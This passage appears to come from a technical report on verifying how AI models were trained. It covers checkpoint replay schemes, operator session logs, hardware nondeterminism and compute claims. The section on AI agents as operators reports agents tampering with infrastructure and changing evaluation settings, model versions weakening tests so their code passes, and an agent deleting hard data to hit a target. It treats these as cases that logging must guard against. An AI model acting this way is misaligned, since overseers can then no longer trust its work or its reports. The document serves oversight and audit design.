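SciCheck, from November 2026, also reduces what the trainer must store, but leaves the replay to an outside verifier. At the end of each epoch, or pass through the data, the trainer publishes one Merkle root covering that epoch's checkpoints. Each checkpoint contains the weights, the optimizer state, the order of the batches, and the state of any random changes to the images. A public random number then determines which stretches of training the verifier will test, and the trainer deletes the checkpoints for the others.

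Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea on three small networks with about 100,000 to 500,000 weights. They did not build the system for publishing the roots. In some runs, the trainer skipped the last 10 per cent of training and invented the records for it. The verifier replayed ten stretches of 50 steps, so its chance of missing every invented stretch should have been at most 0.9^10, or 35 per cent. Between 31 and 49 per cent of these runs passed, depending on the network. To catch at least 95 per cent of such runs, the verifier would need to replay 29 stretches.

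One weakness of SciCheck is that the verifier announces its choices epoch by epoch. If the trainer knows the verifier will test ten stretches, it can cheat without risk once all ten have been announced. Nguyen and colleagues propose choosing each stretch independently with a fixed probability, so that the trainer learns nothing about later choices from earlier ones.

SciCheck also compares statistics from the run, such as the size of the gradients, with those from a model the verifier trains. Verification therefore takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model once. The statistics exposed some kinds of tampering, but when a trainer invented part of a run by copying its own earlier statistics and adding a little noise, none of the detectors did much better than chance. Loss curves like those Upstage presented are similar evidence, and a forger could probably imitate them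 too. The saved states are harder to fake because a verifier can calculate what should follow from them.

OVIG, which Su and colleagues also published in 2026, is for customers who pay an outside provider to further train an existing model. The provider commits to a single ordered list of states, each including any optimizer state. Each interval ends at the same entry where the next begins. The first state must match the customer's model and the last must match the returned one, so the provider can't submit intervals from another run.

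A committee replays a random sample of the intervals. At the end of each one, it calculates the gradient for the same batch with the provider's weights and with the replayed weights, rather than measuring the distance between the two sets of weights. It then checks whether the gradients differ by more than a limit that Su and colleagues set from honest replays on ten types of graphics processor. In their tests, the check caught every provider that dropped part of a batch, reused old gradients, secretly lowered the precision or altered the data. Attacks that pushed the model towards wrong answers had defeated the distance check at intervals of 2,000 steps, but they all failed against OVIG.

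With intervals of that length and 5 per cent of them replayed, a committee of five would add 14.3 per cent to the run's compute. The estimate is for a run that trains only 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's weights. Saving a state every 2,000 steps instead of every step would cut storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes.

OVIG relies on most of the committee being honest, and Su and colleagues exclude direct attacks on the optimizer state. A provider that falsifies a single interval has a 95 per cent chance of escaping detection. To discourage this, the provider pays a deposit, about 493 dollars in the example, and loses it if the committee finds a false interval. That may deter a provider who wants to save on computing costs, but a company trying to pass off a foreign model as its own in a national competition could have much more to gain.

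The four schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | What the trainer commits to | Who replays, and when | Largest test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Learning | Weights every k steps | Verifier, after training | ResNet-50 | Forged records can pass |
| OVIG | Ordered list of states | Committee, after training | Qwen3-4B, with part of the weights trained | Needs an honest majority |
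| Training Witnesses | Sketch and hashes at every step | Program on the trainer's machine, during training | 2 billion weights | Trainer might alter the program |
| SciCheck | One root per epoch | Verifier, after training | About 500,000 weights | No link between stretches |

### Which weights to keep

A hash is enough when the verifier can get the file elsewhere, for example, when an evaluator checks that the model being sold is the one it tested.

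If a replay gives the same bits, the trainer can also delete most intermediate checkpoints. Suppose the trainer logs the hashes of ten checkpoints but keeps only the first checkpoint. A verifier can start from that one, recompute the other nine and compare their hashes with the logged ones. The first mismatch shows which stretch of the run to investigate. The trainer saves storage, but the verifier may have to repeat more of the run to reach that stretch.

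If training can't be replayed exactly, the trainer has to keep the full state at the start of every stretch of training that someone may want to test, and at least the weights at the end. Shavit expects trainers to keep such checkpoints until an inspector has examined them, and notes that each may take up terabytes. The states before and after a conversion, merge, manual edit or optimizer-state rebuild deserve priority, because a verifier can't test these events from the ordinary training steps around them.

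Deleting everything outside a random sample, as SciCheck does, can leave no evidence for answering questions that arise later. Upstage was accused over its model's origin after training had finished. The first checkpoints would have been the most useful evidence, but a random sample could easily have missed them. Training Witnesses has a similar problem. If someone found a year later how to alter its protected program, there would be no saved states from which to repeat the checks.

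A trainer should therefore keep a basic set of checkpoints for some time after release, even if another system has already tested the run. It should also log each deletion, so that a verifier can tell a file deleted in a routine clean-up from one that disappeared after an accusation.

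## What do records of operator sessions add?

Configuration diffs, data manifests and checkpoint hashes show what happened to a model, but not who caused a change, on whose authority, or whether anyone could have changed the run without leaving a log entry. In the hypothetical run whose learning rate fell after step 40,000, the configuration diff would look the same whether an engineer planned the change or an intruder made it with a stolen password.

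ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, had a dispute with an intern over who had interfered with a model training project. The company dismissed the intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with the project, as Chen reported in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. ByteDance denied that the episode had affected its commercial projects or large language models, and called online reports of the damage exaggerated. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleged that the intern had tampered with the project in June and July, which the intern repeatedly denied. ByteDance then sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about 1.1 million dollars), an unusually large claim against an intern, as Insurance Journal (2024) notes.

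In a case like this, a replay might show that someone had interfered with the calculation, but it couldn't show who did it. For that, a court would need a record of operator sessions, the periods in which a person or an AI agent had access to the run and could change it. The court would also want a commitment to that record made before the dispute, because the company that keeps the log is one of the parties.

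### Four depths of record

A trainer can record a session in more or less detail. The table shows what the record might contain at each level if someone logged as operator 31 had lowered the learning rate in the invented run.

| Depth | Entry in the example | What a verifier can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access granted | Operator 31 may change settings from 14:00 to 18:00 | Who could have made the change | Whether they did anything |
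| Commands issued | At 14:20 operator 31 requests a learning rate of 0.0002 | Who asked for the change, and when | Whether the request took effect |
| Effects on the run | The learning rate falls from 0.0003 to 0.0002 at step 40,001 | Which value to use in a replay | Who caused the change |
| Full session capture | A recording of everything operator 31 typed and saw | What the operator tried, and what they had in front of them | What they discussed elsewhere |

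Only the access record covers what people could have done. To help rule out a hidden change, it has to include every account that could write to the training machines, the checkpoint storage or the log itself, including those of administrators and often a cloud provider's staff. If only the training program's own account could write to the checkpoint storage, an engineer who wanted to replace a file would have needed a new permission, and the log would show the grant. But whoever controls the system that grants permissions could give themselves access and erase the entry afterwards, unless the system sends each grant straight to a log whose root the trainer publishes regularly.

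A reader can learn almost nothing from a logged command such as "Run repair.py" unless the log also contains a hash of that script.

The records are most useful when a verifier compares them. Each effect should have a matching command, each command should fall within a session, and each session should have a grant that permits the command. If a log shows 212 changes to settings but 211 matching commands, the unmatched change came from an automatic rule, a fault in the program, or someone who bypassed the normal route. The comparison can also help explain accidents, such as when Marin trained for some 6,000 steps without its update filter. A matching command would have pointed to an operator's mistake, and the lack of one to a bug.

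This comparison can't reveal a change that left no record of a command or an effect, such as an edit to the weights in the computer's memory. A replay might expose the edit, and the access record would then narrow down who could have made it.

A verifier can test by computation whether certain settings and data produce certain weights, but not whether the operator named in a session record was the person at the keyboard. A dishonest organisation could invent both the operator and the session. If each operator signs commands with a personal key, the organisation can't easily blame a real employee for a command, although it could still issue a second key in that employee's name. Session records therefore help most when the organisation is honest but an employee, an intruder or an AI agent is not.

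### A worked design

*Interactive Training 2* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software that lets people and AI agents change a training run while it is in progress, and records the commands and their effects in one journal.

The training program first declares which settings an operator can change and which actions, such as saving a checkpoint, they can request. Each setting has a data type and can have a permitted range. Each request contains the action and its details, along with the request's source, identifier and time. People, scripts and AI agents all send requests in this format to a single queue.

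Requests can arrive at any moment, but the program applies them only at control points, which the developers usually place between training steps. It processes queued requests one at a time, and every accepted change takes effect before the next step begins. A verifier can therefore tell whether a change came before or after a given step.

Every request receives a result, even if the program rejects it or doesn't recognise the action. Requests, results, measurements and checkpoints all go into the journal as events with increasing sequence numbers.

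The software also shows why a log must record each command's effect as well as the command. If someone requests a value outside the permitted range, the software uses the nearest permitted value. In the sample code, the learning rate can't exceed 0.01, so a request for 0.02 would set it to 0.01. A verifier who had only the request would replay the run with twice the real learning rate.

Zhang and colleagues trace one request through a run in which an AI agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, supervised the training of a small language model to classify film reviews:

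1. At 6:01:46 the agent asks the program to save a checkpoint.
2. The queue gives the request an identifier.
3. At the next control point, the program runs the code that saves checkpoints, and the journal records a success.
4. Two seconds later, another event in the journal gives the step, 200, and the model's evaluation loss, 0.2709.

A verifier can tell from these entries that the agent asked for the checkpoint, that the program saved it, and which step it belongs to. But the description of the last event doesn't include a hash of the file, so a provenance log would have to add one.

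It would also need stronger protection for the journal. Sequence numbers reveal a missing entry only if nobody has renumbered the rest, and the design doesn't link the events by hash. Zhang and colleagues also don't describe a signature that would stop one operator from naming another as the source of a request. The journals they released from five example projects are summaries that list 1,207 successful actions from 47 rounds of training with the agent. Someone looking for a refused request, such as an attempt to load another model's weights, would need the full stream of events.

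The most important omission is any change made outside the interface. An engineer with direct access to the machine could replace a checkpoint file while the run was paused, and the journal would show only an ordinary pause and restart. Such a journal can be complete only if the trainer removes direct write access, except for one emergency route that creates its own entries. In Zhang and colleagues' view, high-stakes use of their software also requires approval gates, resource limits, rollback rules and safety checks suited to the task. The largest model in their examples had about 600 million weights, so the design remains untested on a run the size of Marin 32B.

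### Approvals and emergency access

The source of a request shows who acted, but not whether they had permission to make that change. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, argue that engineering tools often leave out who approved a change and why. They propose keeping these decisions in the same hash-chained log as the technical events. Their design has entries for approvals, for waivers that allow limited departures from the usual controls, and for attestations about matters such as licences. Each entry names the person responsible, gives a reason or statement, and identifies what the decision applies to.

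An approval for the change to the learning rate might look like this:

```
entry            1479
type             approval
owner            operator 8
covers           settings 51aa... -> e07b...
reason           unstable loss since step 39,200
valid            steps 40,000 to 40,500
```

The two hashes match those in entry 1482, the configuration diff for the change, so the approval covers only that change. A verifier can also check that the approval came before the change, that the change fell within the permitted steps, and that operator 31 didn't approve their own request.

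A program can enforce such rules. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of requiring approval before a model goes into service. A trainer could also require approval for new reward code, or for any command that loads weights from outside the run.

But approvals take time, and a run that fails at night can leave thousands of processors idle. So trainers need a way to give an operator direct access in an emergency. In one invented case from the proposal by Ojewale and colleagues, a bank's chatbot gives a customer unsuitable advice. The bank's investigators need to find out whether anyone applied an emergency fix and who authorised it, but in many organisations that information is spread across emails and several software systems.

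The log entry for emergency access should record the operator's name, the reason, who authorised the access, and when it automatically expires. If nobody authorised it in advance, the entry should record that too, and any later review should have its own date so that nobody mistakes it for prior approval.

The log also needs hashes of the full training state from immediately before and after the session. If they match, the operator did not change the training state, and the verifier only has to check the code, settings and data files for changes. If they differ, the session counts as a manual edit, and the entry must describe that edit exactly enough for a verifier to repeat it. Marin's team inserted a rebuilt optimizer state during its failed repairs, which would have needed such an entry.

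### AI agents as operators

AI agents now do much of the work that these records describe. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude now writes 90 per cent of its own code, citing the prospectus that Anthropic published in October for its stock-market listing. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) cites a revised version, which says that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September. It also says that the average amount of code added per engineer per day from July to September was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

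These figures cover the company's code in general, not how often Claude changes a live training run. But Anthropic also estimates that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). A log designed only for human operators would therefore probably misdescribe much of what happens there.

An agent often works through the account of the engineer who started it. If an engineer starts 20 agents this way, the log may show one person making 20 changes in the same minute, and a verifier can't tell which of them the engineer knew about. Each agent therefore needs a session entry of its own:

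```
session          2207
operator         AI agent, model version 4f1c...
instructed by    operator 31
instruction      b802...
started by       session 2195
permissions      read measurements; save checkpoints;
                 set learning rate between 0 and 0.0003
opened           after step 39,640
closed           after step 40,210
```

The model version matters because a fault in one version can affect every session that used it. If researchers discover that a version tends to weaken tests so that its code passes, the trainer can search the log for every change that version made. The entry also shows whether the agent was an earlier version of the model being trained, which matters to anyone worried that a model might influence its successor.

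Recording who gave an instruction, along with the instruction's hash, helps distinguish a bad instruction from a bad response to a reasonable one. If the instruction was "keep the loss stable" and the agent deleted the difficult examples from the data, the engineer didn't ask for the deletion, though they may have given the agent more access than it needed. Agents can also start other agents, so each agent session's entry names the session that started it. A verifier can follow these references back to a person, just as they can follow checkpoint hashes back to step 0.

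The list of permissions lets a verifier test claims such as "no AI agent could change the reward code". In Interactive Training 2, only humans may use destructive actions or change the agent's configuration. Limits like these work only if the agent can't get around them. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI tampered with the company's infrastructure, and some changed evaluation settings, during a wider incident that OpenAI reviews in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A separate program that the agent can't alter should therefore write the log. An agent's summary of its own work helps a verifier find the right entries, but it is weak evidence that nothing else happened.

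Agents also make it harder to judge what a human approval is worth. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. If an engineer needed one hour to check a day's code in 2024, checking 45 times as much at the same pace would take 45 hours. Reviewers have to read faster, read only part of the code, or rely on other AI systems to check it.

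The times in the log can give some idea of how carefully people reviewed changes. Someone who approved 120 changes in an hour averaged 30 seconds per approval. They may have read the changes earlier, so this doesn't prove carelessness, but a verifier who wants to inspect a few changes closely could start with these. If an AI reviewer checked the code first, the approval record should include the AI's model version and report.

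### The case against recording everything

A trainer could avoid deciding which commands matter by recording every session in full. For human operators, the recording would include everything they type and see on their screens. It can show things that a record of settings changes can't, for example that an operator looked at a competitor's weights before editing a file, or tried three times to switch off a monitor.

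The recording would also include private messages, mistakes and idle moments. Staff who know that a regulator or a court may watch the recording might avoid the official tools, which would make the log less complete. Ojewale and colleagues recommend that logs favour metadata, such as who did what and when, over raw text. They also warn that the existence of logs shouldn't legitimise surveillance of workers, and want access to the logs to be auditable too.

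A more practical difficulty is that recordings can capture passwords. Interactive Training 2 removes access keys for AI services from its built-in records, which it can do because the keys are in a known field. In a screen recording or raw transcript, a password can appear anywhere, including in a command that someone pasted into the wrong window. Once a password is in an append-only log, nobody can delete it without breaking the chain. The trainer should therefore keep recordings outside the log and enter only their hashes. It can then remove a password from a recording and log the removal, or show an auditor a redacted copy.

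For many provenance claims, a full recording of an operator session adds very little. If a verifier has the settings, code, data and training state for a stretch of training, and a replay gives the recorded result, then those inputs produce those weights, whatever the operators typed. A recording is valuable when the other records are incomplete, as in an emergency session with direct access to the machines, or when people disagree about whether someone acted on purpose. In the ByteDance case, a recording might have helped either side.

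Software that runs an AI agent normally produces a transcript of the agent's commands and their results anyway, and capturing it intrudes less on staff than recording their own sessions. The transcript can still contain employees' messages and passwords. It makes sense to keep full transcripts for every agent that can change a run. For people, a trainer can limit full recording to emergency sessions, tell the operator when recording starts, and set a date for deleting the file.

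## When does a hardware change belong in the log?

Chips fail throughout a large training run, and the software moves their work to other chips, often without an operator doing anything. Some of these moves don't affect the weights. Others cause the same code, data and settings to produce different weights, and a verifier who doesn't know about the move could mistake the difference for tampering.

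### How hardware affects a sum

A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 binary digits, so near 100 million it can represent only every eighth whole number. The order of additions can then matter far more than in the earlier sum of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3:

- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the first line, the computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000 before it subtracts, and the 1 disappears.

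Dividing a sum among chips can have the same effect. Suppose a run has to add 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1, whose exact sum is 2. One chip adding from left to right gets 1. If two chips add two numbers each, the first gets 100,000,000 and the second gets −100,000,000, so the total is 0. Errors in real training are usually far smaller, but they can build up from step to step.

A run's parallel layout is how it divides its work among chips. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains how each kind of division affects the sums. Data parallelism gives groups of chips different text and adds up their gradients. Tensor parallelism splits single matrix multiplications, and context parallelism splits long texts. If the number of chips used for any of these changes, the program splits its sums in different places. A communication library then combines the partial sums in an order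 that depends on the message size, the number of chips and the shape of the network.

Within a chip, the order in which numbers are added depends partly on the kernel, a small program that carries out one operation. Libraries often have several kernels for the same operation and may time them to find the fastest, so a new library or driver can change which kernel runs. The circuits also fix part of the order. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), software can't change how one of Nvidia's matrix units adds up its small group of products, and the arrangement differs between chip generations.

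Chips can also differ in ways unrelated to the order of operations. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gensyn trained a small language model whose every training step outsiders can repeat. Gensyn had to deal with some hardware that rounds once when it multiplies and adds, and some that rounds twice. Apple's graphics processors replace extremely small numbers with zero, while Nvidia's normally keep them. The same random seed also produces different numbers on different types of processor.

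### Same data and seed, different weights

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of Nvidia graphics processor. They used the same software version and seed, and switched on the library's deterministic settings, which make repeated runs on one type of chip agree. The weights still differed, and an image classifier's accuracy ranged from 89.9 to 90.7 per cent. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) notes that the documentation for cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network operations, doesn't guarantee bit-identical results across chip architectures for any of its routines.

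Rhyner and colleagues tested two kinds of hardware change on a language model with 8 billion weights. They first trained it for 200 steps on AMD chips and on Nvidia chips, using each vendor's 4-bit arithmetic. The losses differed from the first step onward, by a median of 0.75 per cent and at most 13.34 per cent on web text.

In the other test, they stayed with AMD chips and changed the layout every 40 steps. Ordinary 4-bit training diverged from the uninterrupted run at step 41, just after the first change, and the losses later differed by up to 4.2 per cent. A control run on a single chip, stopped and restarted at the same points, matched the uninterrupted run exactly, so the new layouts caused the difference. Gaps this large may be specific to 4-bit training. When Rhyner and colleagues divided a model among four chips instead of two, 18 times as many of its predicted tokens changed in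 the 4-bit format as in a common 16-bit one.

*Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) reports that Marin 8B moved between types of TPU "while successfully maintaining bit-for-bit reproducibility across preemptions". This probably means that when Google took chips away and the run resumed on the same type, the result matched that of an uninterrupted run, which would agree with the control run on AMD chips. The article reports no test of whether v4 and v5e chips produce identical weights from the same starting state, so a verifier should plan to replay each stretch on the type of chip that originally ran it.

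### Which events matter

| Event | Effect on a replay | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of server replaces a failed one | None if the order of additions stays the same | Step, checkpoint, old and new serial numbers |
| Number of chips or layout changes | Sums change order, and batches may change | Full state, new layout, order of additions and data |
| Type of chip changes | Rounding and random numbers may change | Full state, chip model, driver and libraries |
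| Some chips drop out while others continue | Updates use less data | Which batches are missing from each step |
| A chip calculates wrongly without an error message | A sound chip gives a different result | Serial number, affected steps, any repair |

Like-for-like replacements are probably the most common hardware change. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3's largest model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, or about one every three hours. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes 78 per cent of them to hardware.

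Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) give newer figures from Meta in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. A job on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server holds eight chips, Llama 3's rate was about 3.8, so reliability has improved. But clusters have also grown, and Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 chips. Failures are much rarer in smaller runs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 chips, and the *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) reports an average of four days between hardware failures.

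A short entry is enough when hardware is replaced, but the trainer should check that the replacement is like for like. A new server in another part of the network could make the communication library combine partial sums in a different order. The log should record that order, because the number and type of chips may not determine it.

A change in the number of chips can also alter the batches. Donaghy and colleagues point out that conventional data loaders order the data differently when the number of workers changes. To avoid this, they cut the training text into one numbered sequence of windows and give window m to worker m mod R, where R is the number of workers. Worker 1 gets windows 1, 5 and 9 when there are four workers and windows 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 when there are two, but each batch as a whole stays the same. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with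 Zephon* (2026) describes another loader that keeps the batches the same.

An entry for a change of layout in an invented run might look like this:

```
entry               2290
type                hardware change
takes effect        step 61,001
starting state      c4d8...  (full training state after step 61,000)
chips               512 -> 384, same model
layout              64 data groups of 8 -> 48 data groups of 8
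sequences per group 24 -> 32
order of additions  a91e... -> 7c02...
data order          33b6...  (unchanged)
reason              failed servers, no spares
```

The batch holds 1,536 sequences before and after the change, since 64 × 24 = 48 × 32. The change doesn't affect which sequences a verifier needs to replay the next step, but the verifier must add up their gradients in the new order.

With newer methods of handling failures, even a brief fault can affect the weights. Normally, when one chip fails, the whole run stops and returns to a checkpoint. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that with 100,000 chips, this would leave only 44 per cent of the time for training. In their system, only the group containing the failed chip stops, which raises the share to 80 per cent. That group contributes no data while it is stopped, and when it returns, it sends a gradient of zero for one step while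 it loads the current weights. In tests on 256 chips, these gaps did not significantly affect the final model's quality. But a verifier who replays the planned batches would include text that the stopped group never processed.

### Chips that make mistakes

In silent data corruption, a faulty chip gives a wrong result without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta blamed this corruption for six of Llama 3's interruptions, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. On Meta's newer job, numerical errors and silent corruption together caused 37 of 678 interruptions. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million.

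Most corruption is harder to spot. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that the loss can stay similar while the weights drift away from those a healthy machine would produce, so a normal-looking loss curve doesn't rule out corruption. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested a purpose-built detector by injecting errors into two small models. The detector caught 71 per cent of the errors in one model and 63 per cent in the other. A trainer that honestly logs every fault it notices will therefore probably have an incomplete list.

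The log entry for a hardware fault depends on how the trainer responds. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) recommends repeating the most recent step when a detector flags a fault. If the repeated step replaces the faulty one, the fault has no effect on the weights and a short entry is enough. If training continues from the corrupted state, no properly working chip can reproduce the faulty step, so the trainer should keep the states before and after it, as for a manual edit.

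A dishonest trainer could falsify a training step and blame a faulty chip. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that a mismatch doesn't show whether a fault or cheating caused it. Checks no longer deter anyone if trainers can explain away every mismatch as a malfunction, but no agreement will last if verifiers treat every malfunction as fraud.

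Serial numbers can help with this problem, because faults tend to recur on the same machines. Meta traced its 37 interruptions to seven servers. It developed a test that repeats a short deterministic training run on individual servers and compares the checkpoints. A trainer who blames a particular chip could let the verifier run a similar test on it. The trainer's explanation is more credible if they logged the fault before learning which steps the verifier would replay. An intermittent fault may not show up again, so a test that finds no fault doesn't prove fraud. The verifier can also examine what the unexplained change does, since a random fault is very unlikely to change the model in a way that is useful to the trainer.

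### The cost of an exact replay

A trainer can avoid many of these disputes by making its calculations repeat exactly, though this slows training. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports the slowdown for a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100 chips. Training took 1.6 per cent longer with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 per cent with 4,096, and 8.2 per cent with 8,192. Most of the extra time went into calculating gradients for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another.

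These figures don't include tensor parallelism, which large runs often use. Nvidia's fast method of adding results within a server didn't always give bit-identical results for messages above 128 megabytes, and the settings that fixed the order of addition cut communication speed by 64 or 89 per cent. The faster setting could add 6 to 10 per cent to the time each step takes, though Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that chips could hide much of this delay by calculating while they wait. They propose a custom routine that would avoid the slowdown, but haven't built it.

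At least one leading developer has accepted the drawbacks of determinism. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software for DeepSeek-V4 as deterministic from end to end. Developers also have their own reasons to want determinism. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at ByteDance that compares two runs bit by bit to find where they first differ. The system has detected more than 21 cases of silent corruption and helped engineers find software bugs in minutes instead of days.

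Determinism on one type of chip still leaves the verifier needing the same type of chip. Removing that restriction costs more:

| Method | Where results match | Reported cost | Test of matching results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic kernels, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Same chip type and layout | 1.6–8.2% more time | 7 billion weights, eight chips |
| Exact addition, Rhyner and colleagues | AMD and Nvidia chips, several layouts | 11.8–60.5% more time with larger inputs | 8 billion weights, 200 steps |
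| One fixed order and rounding rule, Donaghy and colleagues | Nvidia and Apple chips, ordinary processors | 5.2–6.8 times the running time | 1.6 billion weights, 400 billion tokens |

Rhyner and colleagues limit the overhead by checking whether a fast 4-bit calculation was exact and repeating it only if they can't confirm this. When nothing is rounded, the order of operations doesn't affect the result. Their method doesn't yet cover other number formats. Donaghy and colleagues had the highest overhead, but a volunteer with an ordinary computer can repeat a single step of their run and compare the result with a published hash.

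The log can also help a different chip reach the same result. Srivastava and colleagues calculate in higher precision than they need and then round. Two chips usually round to the same value, but occasionally their results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in the doubtful cases, and the verifier rounds the same way. This method produced identical weights on all three types of chip, though the largest model had only 117 million weights.

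### What a tolerance lets through

If the trainer didn't make its run repeatable, the verifier has to accept a replay that comes close enough. Srivastava and colleagues blame this leeway for the forged Proof-of-Learning records. Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem when looking for bugs. A difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in one part of a model but a serious error in another, and a looser limit can hide small errors that always go in the same direction.

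Suppose a verifier accepts any difference up to 0.001 in a particular weight after each stretch. A trainer who secretly adds 0.0009 to that weight in each of 500 stretches passes every check, and the changes add up to 0.45. Honest rounding errors of the same size that went up or down at random would typically total about 0.02 (0.0009 × √500). Verifiers should therefore also check whether the differences from many stretches point in the same direction. This check won't expose a trainer who makes only a few false changes, and real rounding errors aren't always random.

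Good hardware records reduce the need for a tolerance. If the original run was deterministic and the verifier can use the same chip type, layout and kernels, the replay should match the original exactly. Without those records, the verifier has to allow for every difference that unknown hardware could have caused.

### Claims about total compute

Some provenance claims concern how much calculation a run used. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A hardware inventory lists the chips a trainer had, with their serial numbers and the periods when each was in use. It gives an upper limit:

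largest possible total = number of chips × operations per second × seconds

Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second can perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. A trainer who declares 9 × 10²⁴ operations claims to have used 35 per cent of that capacity, which is plausible. If the trainer declares 3 × 10²⁴, the figure falls to 12 per cent, and the verifier should ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time. The explanation may be innocent. Donaghy and colleagues used only about 5 per cent of their chips' capacity because their repeatable calculations were slow, compared with 27 to 41 per cent for standard software.

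Unexplained chip time can also point to a training branch missing from the log. But the inventory has to cover every chip the trainer could use, including those it rented elsewhere.

### Evidence from outside the trainer's software

A trainer who controls both the log and the inventory could falsify them together. A network tap gives the verifier a separate record. In Cankaya's design, a glass splitter copies the light in a data centre's cables, and a device hashes the copied traffic. Only the hashes leave the building. The verifier can later pick some hashes and require the trainer to produce the traffic that generated them.

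Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would use taps between servers as part of a larger proof system. If the calculations and messages are deterministic, replaying a logged step must reproduce the traffic the tap recorded. A trainer who logged an invented run while its chips trained another model would fail this test. The tap can also reveal undeclared steps, because servers that train a model together normally exchange data at every step. If the tap recorded 120,000 rounds of exchange and the log has 100,000 steps, the trainer must explain the extra 20,000 rounds.

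Taps between servers can't capture traffic inside a server, where much tensor-parallel communication takes place, and they would miss a small run that fits on one machine. The links that carry gradients are extremely fast, so Cankaya thinks taps there may have to record random samples. Cankaya also lists splitting such fast signals under realistic conditions as an open engineering question.

Shavit proposes that the chips' built-in software occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory, which an inspector could later retrieve. The trainer would have to show which logged run produced those weights. Each chip may hold only part of a model, so the inspector would also need the layout record to match the snapshot with the right part of a checkpoint. The method works only if the trainer cannot alter the built-in software and inspectors know where the chips are.

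Cankaya suggests a way to test memory from outside the chip. The verifier asks for a random piece of the data that a server supposedly holds and measures how quickly the answer arrives. Local memory responds in about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching the data from another server adds 1 to 2 microseconds. The verifier could also fill the memory with random data to show that no hidden program remains, but this would interrupt training. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

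## How large would the log be?

The records described so far range from a 32-byte hash to a checkpoint of several terabytes. For a very large run, the hashes and short entries would fit on a laptop, but the files they refer to could fill a data centre's storage several times over. The trainer therefore has to decide which files to keep and for how long.

The estimate here is for a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) with 405 billion weights, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, like the largest Llama 3 model. It assumes 1.2 million steps, the length of the learning-rate schedule in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The real number was probably a little lower. Apart from a brief start with smaller batches, Meta used about 8 million tokens per step until the model had seen 2.87 trillion, and 16 million after that:

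2.87 trillion / 8 million + 12.73 trillion / 16 million ≈ 1.15 million steps

If "million" here means 2²⁰, as it often does for batch sizes, the result is 1.10 million. The totals for records written at every step may therefore be 4 to 9 per cent too high.

The number of some records depends instead on how long the run lasts. Meta's chips each performed about 400 trillion operations per second, so 16,384 of them would need 67 days for the run's 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 75 days if they spent 90 per cent of the time training. At that speed, a step with the largest batch takes about 6 seconds.

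### Entries and hashes

If the trainer writes 1 kilobyte per step, these records take up 1.2 gigabytes over the run. A kilobyte has room for ten hashes, a signature and several dozen numbers, such as the loss and the learning rate.

The data hashes take up more space. Storing one hash for each of the 1.9 billion sequences would take 61 gigabytes. Storing one for each document instead would take 499 gigabytes, if documents average 1,000 tokens.

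Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also propose hashing six tensors (arrays of intermediate results) in every layer at every step, so that a verifier can later test a small part of the calculation. Llama 3's largest model has 126 layers:

6 × 126 × 32 bytes × 1.2 million ≈ 29 gigabytes

This assumes one hash covers the whole batch. If each of Meta's 128 data-parallel groups hashed its own share, the total would be 3.7 terabytes.

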